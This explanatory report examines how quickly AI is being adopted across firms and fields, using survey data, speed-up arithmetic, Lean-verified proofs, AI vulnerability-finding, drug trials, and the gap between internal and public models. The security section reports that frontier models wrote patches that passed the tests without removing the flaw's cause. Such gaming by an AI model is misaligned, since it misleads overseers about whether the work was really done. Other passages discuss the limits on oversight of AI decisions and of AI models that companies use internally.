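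There is some evidence that firms have sped up their adoption of AI. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent planned to use AI within six months, and adoption in June matched those plans (Federal Reserve, 2026). In April 2026, about 18 per cent were using it, and firms' plans implied about 22 per cent by autumn, according to a summary on the National Academies website. The actual figure was 24.6 per cent. That gives a k between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on which spring reading we start from. If k is 0.8, half of firms would be using AI by early 2028 and 90 per cent by the end of 2030.

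Half a year of survey data is weak evidence of a trend. In September 2025, a widely shared chart showed AI use at large firms falling from about 14 to 12 per cent (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*), but their use has since grown faster than that of firms of any other size.

The Census Bureau also keeps changing its question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and the share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent, which also gives a k of about 0.5. It then asked about AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 per cent, so joining the two series would show a sudden surge that never happened. On 19 October 2026, after an executive order, the bureau changed the wording again, to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or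 AI)", so later readings may not be comparable either.

AI has reached individuals much faster than earlier consumer technologies did. Facebook needed eight and a half years to get to a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. But most of ChatGPT's users already had a phone and an internet connection, and trying it takes a minute. The speed of consumer adoption is therefore a poor guide to how long a company will take to reorganise its work around AI.

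Business technologies are a closer comparison. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives and found adoption "widespread but shallow", consisting mostly of subscriptions. Executives perceived productivity gains that had not yet fully appeared in revenue, as happened with earlier general-purpose technologies. But those technologies came with heavy investment in new equipment, while the typical firm has invested little in equipment for AI. Adoption may therefore be faster this time. The low investment may also mean that most firms have not yet begun the reorganisation that made earlier technologies profitable.

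### Nine in ten executives saw no effect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how adoption has affected firms so far. Working with central banks, the researchers surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, 89 per cent of executives reported that it had no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 per cent reported no effect on employment.

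This is less surprising given that executives themselves use AI for 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, they would gain less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. Yotzov and colleagues measure labour productivity as sales per employee, and a gain that small would be hard to notice in that measure.

The Census Bureau found the same for employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7 per cent of firms in the Bureau's winter 2025–26 survey said AI had not changed their headcount in the past six months. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, the figure was 94.6 per cent.

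A Federal Reserve survey of small firms seems to conflict with this. Nearly half used AI, and 71 per cent of those users reported higher productivity, according to Princeton Info's *Census Bureau*. But the 71 per cent figure excludes firms that don't use AI, and an owner who gets through paperwork faster can reasonably report higher productivity even if sales per employee haven't changed.

Executives expect larger but still modest effects over the next three years. On average they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4 per cent, raise output by 0.8 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25 per cent. These forecasts deserve some weight because executives know their own firms, but the executives had no special knowledge of how fast the models would improve, and they answered before most of the progress of 2026. The survey also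 cannot include firms that do not exist yet.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect models to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so a hundred times as many promising molecules would not produce a hundred times as many approved medicines.

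Two of them had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet. It argues that use lags decades behind invention where mistakes are dangerous. Even an AI that could do a job as well as a person, at the same cost, would not automatically replace that person. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction about AI research, where slow adoption or regulation could keep people employed after AI can do their work.

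One reply is that AI can do part of the work of organisational change. Rewriting procedures, moving data, training staff and preparing applications to a regulator all take skilled labour, which is often why they take so long. If AI supplies that labour, organisational change depends partly on capability, and k should rise as the models improve. This argument is weaker for steps that consist of waiting. If a trial has to follow patients for two years, writing the report faster doesn't shorten that period. AI may also help less with redesigning an organisation, which is among the most open-ended kinds of work. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

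But Kapoor and colleagues do not treat the delays as fixed. They ask, for example, whether simulation could replace some drug testing and how regulators could reform. They disagree with people who expect faster change partly because they think people have to reform institutions deliberately, while the others expect sufficiently advanced AI to overcome the obstacles to adoption or make them irrelevant.

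Another reply is that old firms don't have to change, because new ones can organise themselves around AI from the start. JPMorganChase found that 10 per cent of small businesses founded in 2025 had paid for an AI service within six months, while those founded in 2019 took more than six years to reach the same share. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of being new, because there were few AI services worth paying for during much of those six years, but it does show that some new firms now adopt AI within months of being founded.

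How fast AI-built firms could replace older firms depends on how much faster they grow. If their sales rise by a factor of g each year relative to everyone else's, their market share follows the same S-shaped curve, with k = ln(g).

| Yearly growth of AI-built firms relative to the rest | k | Years from 1% to 10% of the market | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 5.9 | 10.8 |
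| 2-fold | 0.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

New firms would therefore have to double their sales relative to their rivals' every year for about a decade to go from 1 to 90 per cent of a market. That is conceivable in software or marketing, where a small team can serve customers anywhere. It is much less likely in hospitals, banking or electricity, where a new company needs licences, buildings and public trust. New firms can also speed up adoption without winning the market, because older firms change sooner when they risk losing customers.

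On present evidence, Kapoor and colleagues are right about most of the economy, because capability is far ahead of use and even the fastest recent estimates of k imply that adoption takes years. Their argument gives less reason to expect k to stay at its current level, and the Census figures for 2026 suggest that it may already be rising.

### When users and value per user both grow

The total effect of AI depends on how many people use it and how much each of them gains:

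total effect = number of users × value per user

If the share of workers relying on AI and the share of working time each of them saves both double every year, the total time saved quadruples every year. The table starts with 5 per cent of workers relying on AI, each saving 1 per cent of their working time.

| Year | Workers who rely on AI | Time each of them saves | Working time saved across the workforce |
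|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 40% | 8% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 80% | 16% | 12.8% |

In the first two years, the saving is too small to find in national statistics. In the fourth year it rises by almost ten percentage points, although neither growth rate has changed. After that, the saving can't keep quadrupling, because only a fifth of the workforce is left to adopt. Even if all of them did and the time each person saves doubled again, the total saving would grow only 2.5-fold in the fifth year.

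Growth in the United States has so far been much slower than this. According to the FRED Blog, the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 per cent between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and the share of all working hours saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent. Both grew by about 20 per cent a year. Dividing the second share by the first shows that the average user saved about 5.7 per cent of their working time at the start and 5.6 per cent at the end. Nearly all of the growth in hours saved therefore came from additional users, even though the models improved greatly over the period.

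The average may hide progress among experienced users, because new users probably save less time and pull it down. The figures also rely on workers' own estimates of time saved, and they leave out improvements in quality and work that nobody would have done without AI. Spending, as measured by AI companies' revenue, has grown much faster, and a minority of heavy users, such as software companies that run agents around the clock, could account for much of that growth. If other users begin to see similar gains, the average time saved per user should start to rise, and the total effect would then grow faster than the number of users for the first time in this survey.

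## Working out which research and decisions speed up first

Adoption is slow on average but varies widely between fields, and much of the difference comes from how long it takes to find out whether a result is good. In November 2026, a mathematician released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and others confirmed it the next day. A drug found with AI entered its final stage of trials in September 2026, and those trials will take years.

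### Proposing, testing and keeping the best

AI often speeds up research by proposing many options, testing them and keeping the best. For example, a model can write a hundred versions of a piece of code and keep the fastest. This works even if most of the options are bad, as long as testing takes little time and money and correctly identifies the good ones.

If one option in 1,000 is an improvement and AI can propose options almost instantly, the time needed to try 1,000 of them depends almost entirely on how long the tests take.

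| Time to test one option | Options tested at once | Time to test 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 17 hours |
| 1 week | 100 | 10 weeks |
| 3 years | 10 | 300 years |

Proposing better options would shorten these times, but proposing them faster would not. If one option in 100 were an improvement, the search would take a tenth as long.

The test also has to be accurate. If it wrongly passes 1 per cent of the bad options, about ten bad ones get through for every real improvement, and somebody has to sort them out by a slower method. The more options AI proposes, the more of this work it creates.

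### Narrow and broad capabilities

Tests of AI training methods are relatively quick, so the narrow capabilities that improve AI could advance faster than the broad ones that most other work needs. Cunningham and colleagues call this clean split a strong simplification, because faster progress in the narrow capabilities would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, such as programming and much of mathematics.

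Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on the pass-through, the percentage by which they rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Broad capabilities accelerate if

total elasticity of the AI research loop + percentage change in the pass-through per 1% rise in efficiency > 1

Suppose the research loop has a total elasticity of 1.2, so AI research accelerates, but the pass-through from efficiency to broad capabilities falls by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in efficiency. The two elasticities, 1.2 and -0.3, sum to 0.9. After efficiency has doubled ten times, it is growing four times as fast as at the start, but each further gain adds only an eighth as much to broad capabilities, so they are growing at half their original rate.

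The pass-through could fall if AI ran short of data about practical work, or rise if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field. Cunningham and colleagues think the link between efficiency and capability has been roughly stable, because ECI scores have risen steadily with the logarithm of compute. But the index relies on tests that a computer can grade, so it is weak evidence about broad capabilities.

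### The arithmetic of a slow step

Even an AI with broad capabilities would not speed up every part of a project. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which two are design and eight are construction, testing and approval. If AI makes design ten times faster, the project still takes 0.2 + 8 = 8.2 years. In general,

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

where f is the share of the time that AI can shorten and k is how many times faster it makes that share.

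| Share of the time that AI can shorten | Whole project if that share is 10 times faster | If it is 100 times faster | If it is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times faster | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Increasing AI's speedup from ten times to 100 times hardly affects the project in the top row, but makes the one in the bottom row more than five times as fast as before. The gap between fields should therefore grow as AI improves, unless people or AI find ways to shorten the slow steps.

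The formula gives the time for one project. A field can also produce more results by running more projects at once or by having fewer of them fail, but the first result still can't arrive until the slow steps are done.

### Mathematics: a computer does the checking

Mathematicians used to check proofs by reading them again and again. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains how Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, reduces this work. A mathematician writes out every step in a formal language, and the computer confirms that each one follows.

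Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. An independent checking program accepted all of it in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several checking programs had accepted the logic.

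A proof written for human readers shows how much time this saves. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof, written without AI, of a more general form of the hypothesis. According to *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), an expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it went online, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

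AI can also check old results in the same way. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, originally took about 100 mathematicians and 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to produce a complete Lean version in 24 days. The work exposed a problem in one published argument. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided that problem by using a different argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

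Finding a proof can still be slow. Torres cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

Understanding a proof also takes time. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them and put Alpöge's last. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a readable guide written with AI's help. Two days after the announcement, the guide ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. AI may speed up this work too, since a Lean version of only 76,000 lines appeared within five days.

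Mathematicians can use a theorem in other proofs as soon as it is proved, but they have to understand its ideas before they can apply them to a different problem. AI therefore speeds up proving theorems more than it speeds up learning from them.

The check was also quick because Lean's main library already contained a carefully vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In an area that nobody has formalised, people first have to write the definitions and check that they capture the intended meaning. The Lean check also does not cover any written proof published alongside the Lean one. Torres describes a paper's argument that the Lean proof released with one of OpenAI's results does not match the written version.

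### Software security: finding flaws is faster than fixing them

*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that AI models found under 20 per cent of software flaws on one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. Through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives other organisations access to its models to look for flaws. It also scans open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source work, shown here as of 2 November.

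| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

The stages do not form a single chain, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without outside review.

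Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, so finding flaws faster would only lengthen the queue. In October it said its models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months and people had reviewed about 6,000. At that pace, reviewing the other 31,590 candidates in the table would take more than two and a half years, even if AI found nothing new.

Sources count the fixes differently. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217, the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that another 4,866 were with maintainers but not marked as fixed. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that maintainers have released fixes for 629 flaws, including those 217, and that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities.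 The count of 629 is the better measure, and it is still only an eighth of the flaws reported. That share should rise as maintainers work through recent reports, though users also have to install the fixes.

Skipping the review passes the work on to maintainers, many of whom have little time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault reports that 19 of the first 34 Stenberg examined were not vulnerabilities.

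AI could also write the fixes, but a fix is harder to check than a flaw. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six complex flaws and seldom got a complete repair. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Optimising against an incomplete test tends to produce such fixes. The flaws were unusually difficult and newer models have since come out, so routine repairs may already go much better.

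Companies that maintain their own code have released fixes faster than open-source projects. In its first update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. These companies can assign staff to review the findings and can release the fixes themselves. Part of the delay in open-source software therefore comes from a shortage of paid reviewers, which more funding could reduce.

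Chan and colleagues suggest that attack and defence could keep pace in digital fields such as cybersecurity, because AI can speed up both. Glasswing's results make this less certain. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while defenders have to confirm each flaw, fix it and get users to install the new version.

### Biology and medicine: waiting for laboratories and patients

Biologists often need a physical experiment to show whether an idea works. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a *Nature* news report.

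If every design had that chance, a laboratory would need to make and test about nine designs for each success, or 26 for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A laboratory can test that many together, so AI can work as an optimiser at this stage. Each round still takes much longer than a computer check, and a protein that binds to its target still needs much more work before it could become a medicine.

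Rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug for lung scarring, shows how much work remains after a drug is designed. In September 2026, its developer, Insilico Medicine, gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last and largest stage of testing before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if everything goes well.

AI could help more by improving the choice of which drugs to test than by speeding up their design. Suppose one in ten drugs entering trials wins approval, and AI raises this to one in five. The trials would take as long as before, but the same number of them would produce twice as many medicines.

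Uneven speed can also be dangerous. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Attackers would therefore gain an advantage even if AI sped up both kinds of design equally.

### Decisions: no quick check

A company that buys a competitor may wait years to see how the purchase turns out, and it never sees what would have happened if it hadn't bought it. Luck affects the result, and the owners and staff may disagree about whether the result was good. AI can list a thousand strategies in minutes, but the company cannot try them all and keep the best.

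How often similar decisions come up also matters. If AI's choice is better than a manager's 60 per cent of the time, it takes about 200 comparisons to distinguish this reliably from chance. A bank that makes thousands of small loans a month could randomly assign applications to AI or to staff and compare how many borrowers repay. A government deciding whether to go to war can't run a trial like this. Organisations can therefore hand over frequent, small decisions based on evidence, but would have to hand over rare, large ones mostly on trust.

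AI companies have measured decision quality in their own research, where an experiment can often show which choice was better. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which the company's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. This is progress in judgement, but weak evidence about hiring or diplomacy, where nobody can test the alternative.

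Security is a less favourable example. Maintainers use severity ratings to decide which flaws to fix first. In an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Maintainers can be wrong too, but they know how people use their software. Claude's ratings alone would give little basis for choosing between most of the flaws.

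Speed makes over-reliance on AI more likely. If AI recommends what to do in 1,000 cases a day and one official has eight hours to approve them, the official has about 29 seconds for each case. The official still formally makes every decision, but has to accept most recommendations without checking them. Over time, the official may also lose the skill to notice a bad one. Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about people who oversee automated AI research.

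Competition can push organisations to delegate anyway. Suppose one firm has people review every decision, makes one a week and gets 90 per cent right. Its rival lets AI decide alone, makes five a week and gets 80 per cent right.

| | People review every decision | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Good decisions per week | 0.9 | 4 |
| Bad decisions per week | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weekly profit if a bad decision costs as much as a good one earns | 0.8 | 3 |
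| Weekly profit if a bad decision costs five times as much | 0.4 | −1 |

The table gives profit as a multiple of what one good decision earns. Delegation is profitable if a mistake costs the firm less than about 3.4 times that amount. This favours delegating decisions such as online advertising, where mistakes cost little and a firm can correct them quickly. But if customers or the public suffer much of the damage, delegation can be profitable for the firm even when it does more harm than good overall.

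Chan and colleagues describe a related pressure between states. Advanced AI could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, and rivals might threaten or take action to prevent that. A commander who expects an enemy to decide within minutes has a reason to delegate decisions to AI, even without evidence that it decides well. A tax office has no such rival, so it can wait for better evidence. The military could therefore automate some decisions before the tax office does, although its mistakes are far harder to undo.

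### How to estimate the speed-up in a given field

A forecaster can estimate how much AI will speed up a field in six steps:

1. Choose an output that people can use, such as an installed security fix or an approved medicine. Candidate flaws and promising molecules are too early in the process.
2. List every step needed to produce it and how long each one takes now, including time spent waiting.
3. Estimate how much AI shortens each step. The gain is likely to be largest where a computer can check the work in minutes, and smallest where people have to wait for patients, construction or courts.
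4. Add up the new times and compare the total with the old one.
5. Find the step with the least capacity, such as expert review or places in trials. It limits how many results the field can produce each year.
6. Allow for any change in the success rate, since fewer failures mean more useful results from the same capacity.

The next table applies the first four steps to an invented drug programme.

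| Step | Years now | Speed-up from AI | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 10-fold | 0.2 |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1 | 2-fold | 0.5 |
| Trials in patients | 6 | 1.2-fold | 5.0 |
| Approval | 1 | 2-fold | 0.5 |
| Whole programme | 10 | 1.6-fold | 6.2 |

A new medicine would arrive 3.8 years sooner. Shorter trials would let researchers test 1.2 times as many drugs a year if the number of trials that can run at once stayed the same. If the success rate also doubled, regulators would eventually approve 2.4 times as many drugs a year.

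The same table shows that trial length matters more than design speed. Making design another ten times faster would save only about nine weeks. If regulators accepted trials that were a year shorter, the programme would take 5.2 years instead of 6.2.

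## Judging why the change would look sudden to the public

People outside the AI companies judge progress from released models, test scores, prices, official statistics and their own impressions. These sources can hide a real acceleration until everyone learns of it at once, or make steady progress look like a jump. A forecaster who confuses the two will react too late to a real acceleration or overreact to steady progress.

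### The gap between internal and public models

Companies use their best models in-house before releasing them, so the models the public sees are some months behind the frontier. The capability gap between in-house and public models equals the pace of progress multiplied by the release lag. At the recent public rate of 14 ECI points a year, a six-month lag leaves a gap of 7 points. If the pace doubles, the gap doubles to 14 points. If the lag also grows to 12 months, the gap reaches 28 points, four times the original gap.

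The next table shows how this would look from outside if the internal pace doubled at month 0. Scores are in ECI points above the best public model at that time.

| Month | Best internal model | Best public model if the lag stays at six months | Best public model if the lag grows to 12 months during the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 21 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 35 | 21 | 7 |
| 18 | 49 | 35 | 21 |

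If the lag is constant, the public sees the acceleration six months late but at its true size. If the lag grows, public models improve by only 7 points in the first year, half the usual gain, while internal models improve twice as fast as before. In the second year, public models gain 28 points. Outsiders would see progress slow down and then quadruple in speed, although the only real acceleration happened a year earlier.

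Something like this may already be happening. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the recent acceleration shows only when the data include internal models. He adds that companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. A company can therefore get more out of a model than the public can, even on the day of its release.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told Axios that employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently, in which case the lag before public release would have no upper limit. The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but some of the models' results are public.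 An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems, so people learned what these models could do before they could use them.

The law does little to inform the public about AI models that companies use internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined the main American and European rules as they stood in January. California and New York both require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. Every quarter, developers must also send regulators a summary of the risks from internal use. These summaries are confidential, leave out the underlying test data, and are not independently checked. Companies have to publish reports only when they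 release a model. The European Union's code of practice similarly asks for detailed model reports only when a company puts a model on the market.

At twice the old pace, a company makes 7 ECI points of progress between quarterly summaries. It can also improve an internal model a little every day, and Kwon and Casper note that the company itself decides when those changes add up to something it must disclose.

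Even when an outside evaluator has unusually good access, the public learns of its findings after a delay. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, had plausibly crossed the company's warning threshold. Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence about its pace.

Regulators could shorten the delay without exposing trade secrets. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies report figures to governments in confidence, such as how they split their compute and what share of their research spending goes on capital. They add that these figures could be totals for the whole industry. Outsiders can already estimate some indicators, such as the number of researchers at each company, from public sources.

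### Reliability thresholds

An agent that sets up a server or files a tax return has to get many steps right in a row. If it makes an error at each step with probability e, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e)^n

The table halves the error rate four times.

| Errors per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task | Success on a 1,000-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
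|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | About 0% | 14 steps |
| 2.5% | 78% | 8% | About 0% | 27 steps |
| 1.25% | 88% | 28% | About 0% | 55 steps |
| 0.63% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% | 111 steps |
| 0.31% | 97% | 73% | 4% | 221 steps |

The last column doubles with every row, which is steady exponential progress. If each doubling takes four months, as it recently has for time horizons, the whole table covers 16 months. Over that period, somebody with a 100-step task would see an agent go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. They could then delegate the task, even though progress had not accelerated.

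Real agents don't fit the formula exactly. Some catch their own mistakes, and an agent that learns to catch half of them gains as much as it would from halving its error rate. Errors also cluster on certain tasks. GPT-5 consistently failed about a third of the tasks near its time horizon because there were particular things it could not do, so lowering its rate of random errors would not help with those tasks.

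Users also differ in how much reliability they need. By Todd's spring figures, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 14-hour tasks half the time but reached an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about one hour. A programmer who can rerun a failed job would therefore have found it useful long before an accountant who has to sign the result. Because the reliability people need varies so much across the economy, improvements in reliability are more likely to cause a sudden change within one occupation, where many people do similar tasks, than everywhere at once.

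### Why a bounded test score bends

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best AI scored about 5 per cent when the set came out in July 2025. 李 (2026) reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Later that month it solved the last problem in the set that no model had solved, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

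A score that cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent follows an S-shaped curve even if the underlying capability rises in a straight line. The table shows values calculated from such a curve between the two FrontierMath scores, not the scores of actual models.

| Months after July 2025 | Score if capability rises steadily | Gain over the previous two months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | – |
| 2 | 12% | 7 points |
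| 4 | 26% | 14 points |
| 6 | 48% | 22 points |
| 8 | 70% | 22 points |
| 10 | 86% | 16 points |
| 12 | 94% | 8 points |
| 14 | 97.6% | 4 points |

The same improvement in capability adds about five times as many points to the score in the middle of the curve as at 5 per cent. An observer watching the score would see progress speed up in the autumn and slow the following summer, even though capability improved at a steady pace.

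On the open-ended ECI scale, OpenAI's best score rose 16 points in 13 months, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for Astra, which is close to the usual rate. Lee gives Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a score of 162, so Astra was only 4 points better. Astra's score of 170 on mathematics alone suggests faster progress there, but most of the sharp rise on Tier 4 can be explained without any acceleration. The two FrontierMath scores are also not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports Astra's result on a second version of the test.

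Other measures of the same release differ even more. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra and its predecessor both scored 61 on a broad index of intelligence. OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with the organisation's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) attributes the higher score to a different setup, a "Provider Adapter". Anyone who compared an older model's score in one setup with Astra's in the other could mistake a change in setup for a leap in ability.

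When scores are near 100 per cent, a test hides real acceleration instead. A model far better than Astra could gain at most 2.4 points on Tier 4. METR had a similar problem by January 2026, when it reported that its updated task set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Researchers then write harder tests, and scores start near zero again. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham introduces a set of 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. If scores on this set rise from 5 to 95 per cent, the rise will look sudden too.

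### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued over a similar effect a few years earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that appeared only in large models. In three-digit addition, for example, accuracy stayed near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If such jumps were real, nobody could predict a larger model's abilities by testing smaller ones.

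Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers marked the answers. For example, the answer to an addition problem counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets a five-digit answer right 3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per digit, it succeeds 59 per cent of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance rose smoothly. In a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong.

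The dispute continued in 2024, when Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a threshold, even with scoring that gave partial credit. Some abilities may therefore really appear abruptly. Researchers have become better at predicting ordinary thresholds by fitting S-shaped curves to many tests at once, as the ECI does.

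The dispute matters less to the public than it did to researchers, because a customer has no use for an invoice with four out of five digits correct. Even if scoring with partial credit shows smooth progress, people notice when the whole answer becomes reliable.

### Cost thresholds and simultaneous adoption

Reliability also affects cost. Suppose an attempt at the 100-step task costs $2 to run and $5 to check, and a failed attempt has to start again from the beginning. Each success then costs about $88 if the agent succeeds 8 per cent of the time, $25 at 28 per cent and $13 at 53 per cent. If a person charges $20 for the same work, the agent becomes cheaper once its success rate passes 35 per cent. A buyer who chooses on price would then switch from never using the agent to always using it, even though the agent had improved gradually.

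Many buyers are more likely to switch to AI at the same time if they pay people similar prices for the work. If AI's running costs fall 3.2-fold a year, its price drops from $20 to $10 in seven months. If people charge between $10 and $20 for most of the work that AI could take over, AI becomes cheaper than people for nearly all of that work within those seven months. If they charge anything from $10 to $10,000, that takes six years.

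List prices can give the wrong impression of this trend. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per unit of text for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis found that Astra used a third as much text on coding tasks, so each task cost about the same, and the results were slightly better. Astra also matched Claude Fable 5's coding score at less than half the cost per task. The cost of a finished task, including checking the work, is a better guide for forecasters.

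Software can also reach all its users at nearly the same time. A carmaker has to build every car, whereas OpenAI planned to give Astra to all its paying ChatGPT users within days of launch. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, so many of them could discover a new ability in the same week, talk about it and copy one another's uses. Most of their surprise would come from the timing of the release. Integration and approval still slow serious use by firms, which is why surveys so far show gradual adoption.

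ChatGPT is the best-known example. OpenAI launched it in November 2022 using a model from a series that had finished training early that year, and developers had been able to use an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020. The free chat window opened the technology to the general public, so to most people more than two years of progress seemed to arrive in one week.

### Experiments on exponential growth

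People would probably be surprised even if they saw every model on the day it was finished. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of numbers that grew exponentially and asked them to continue it. Two-thirds of the participants commonly gave estimates below a tenth of the correct value. The error grew with the growth rate, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with it helped.

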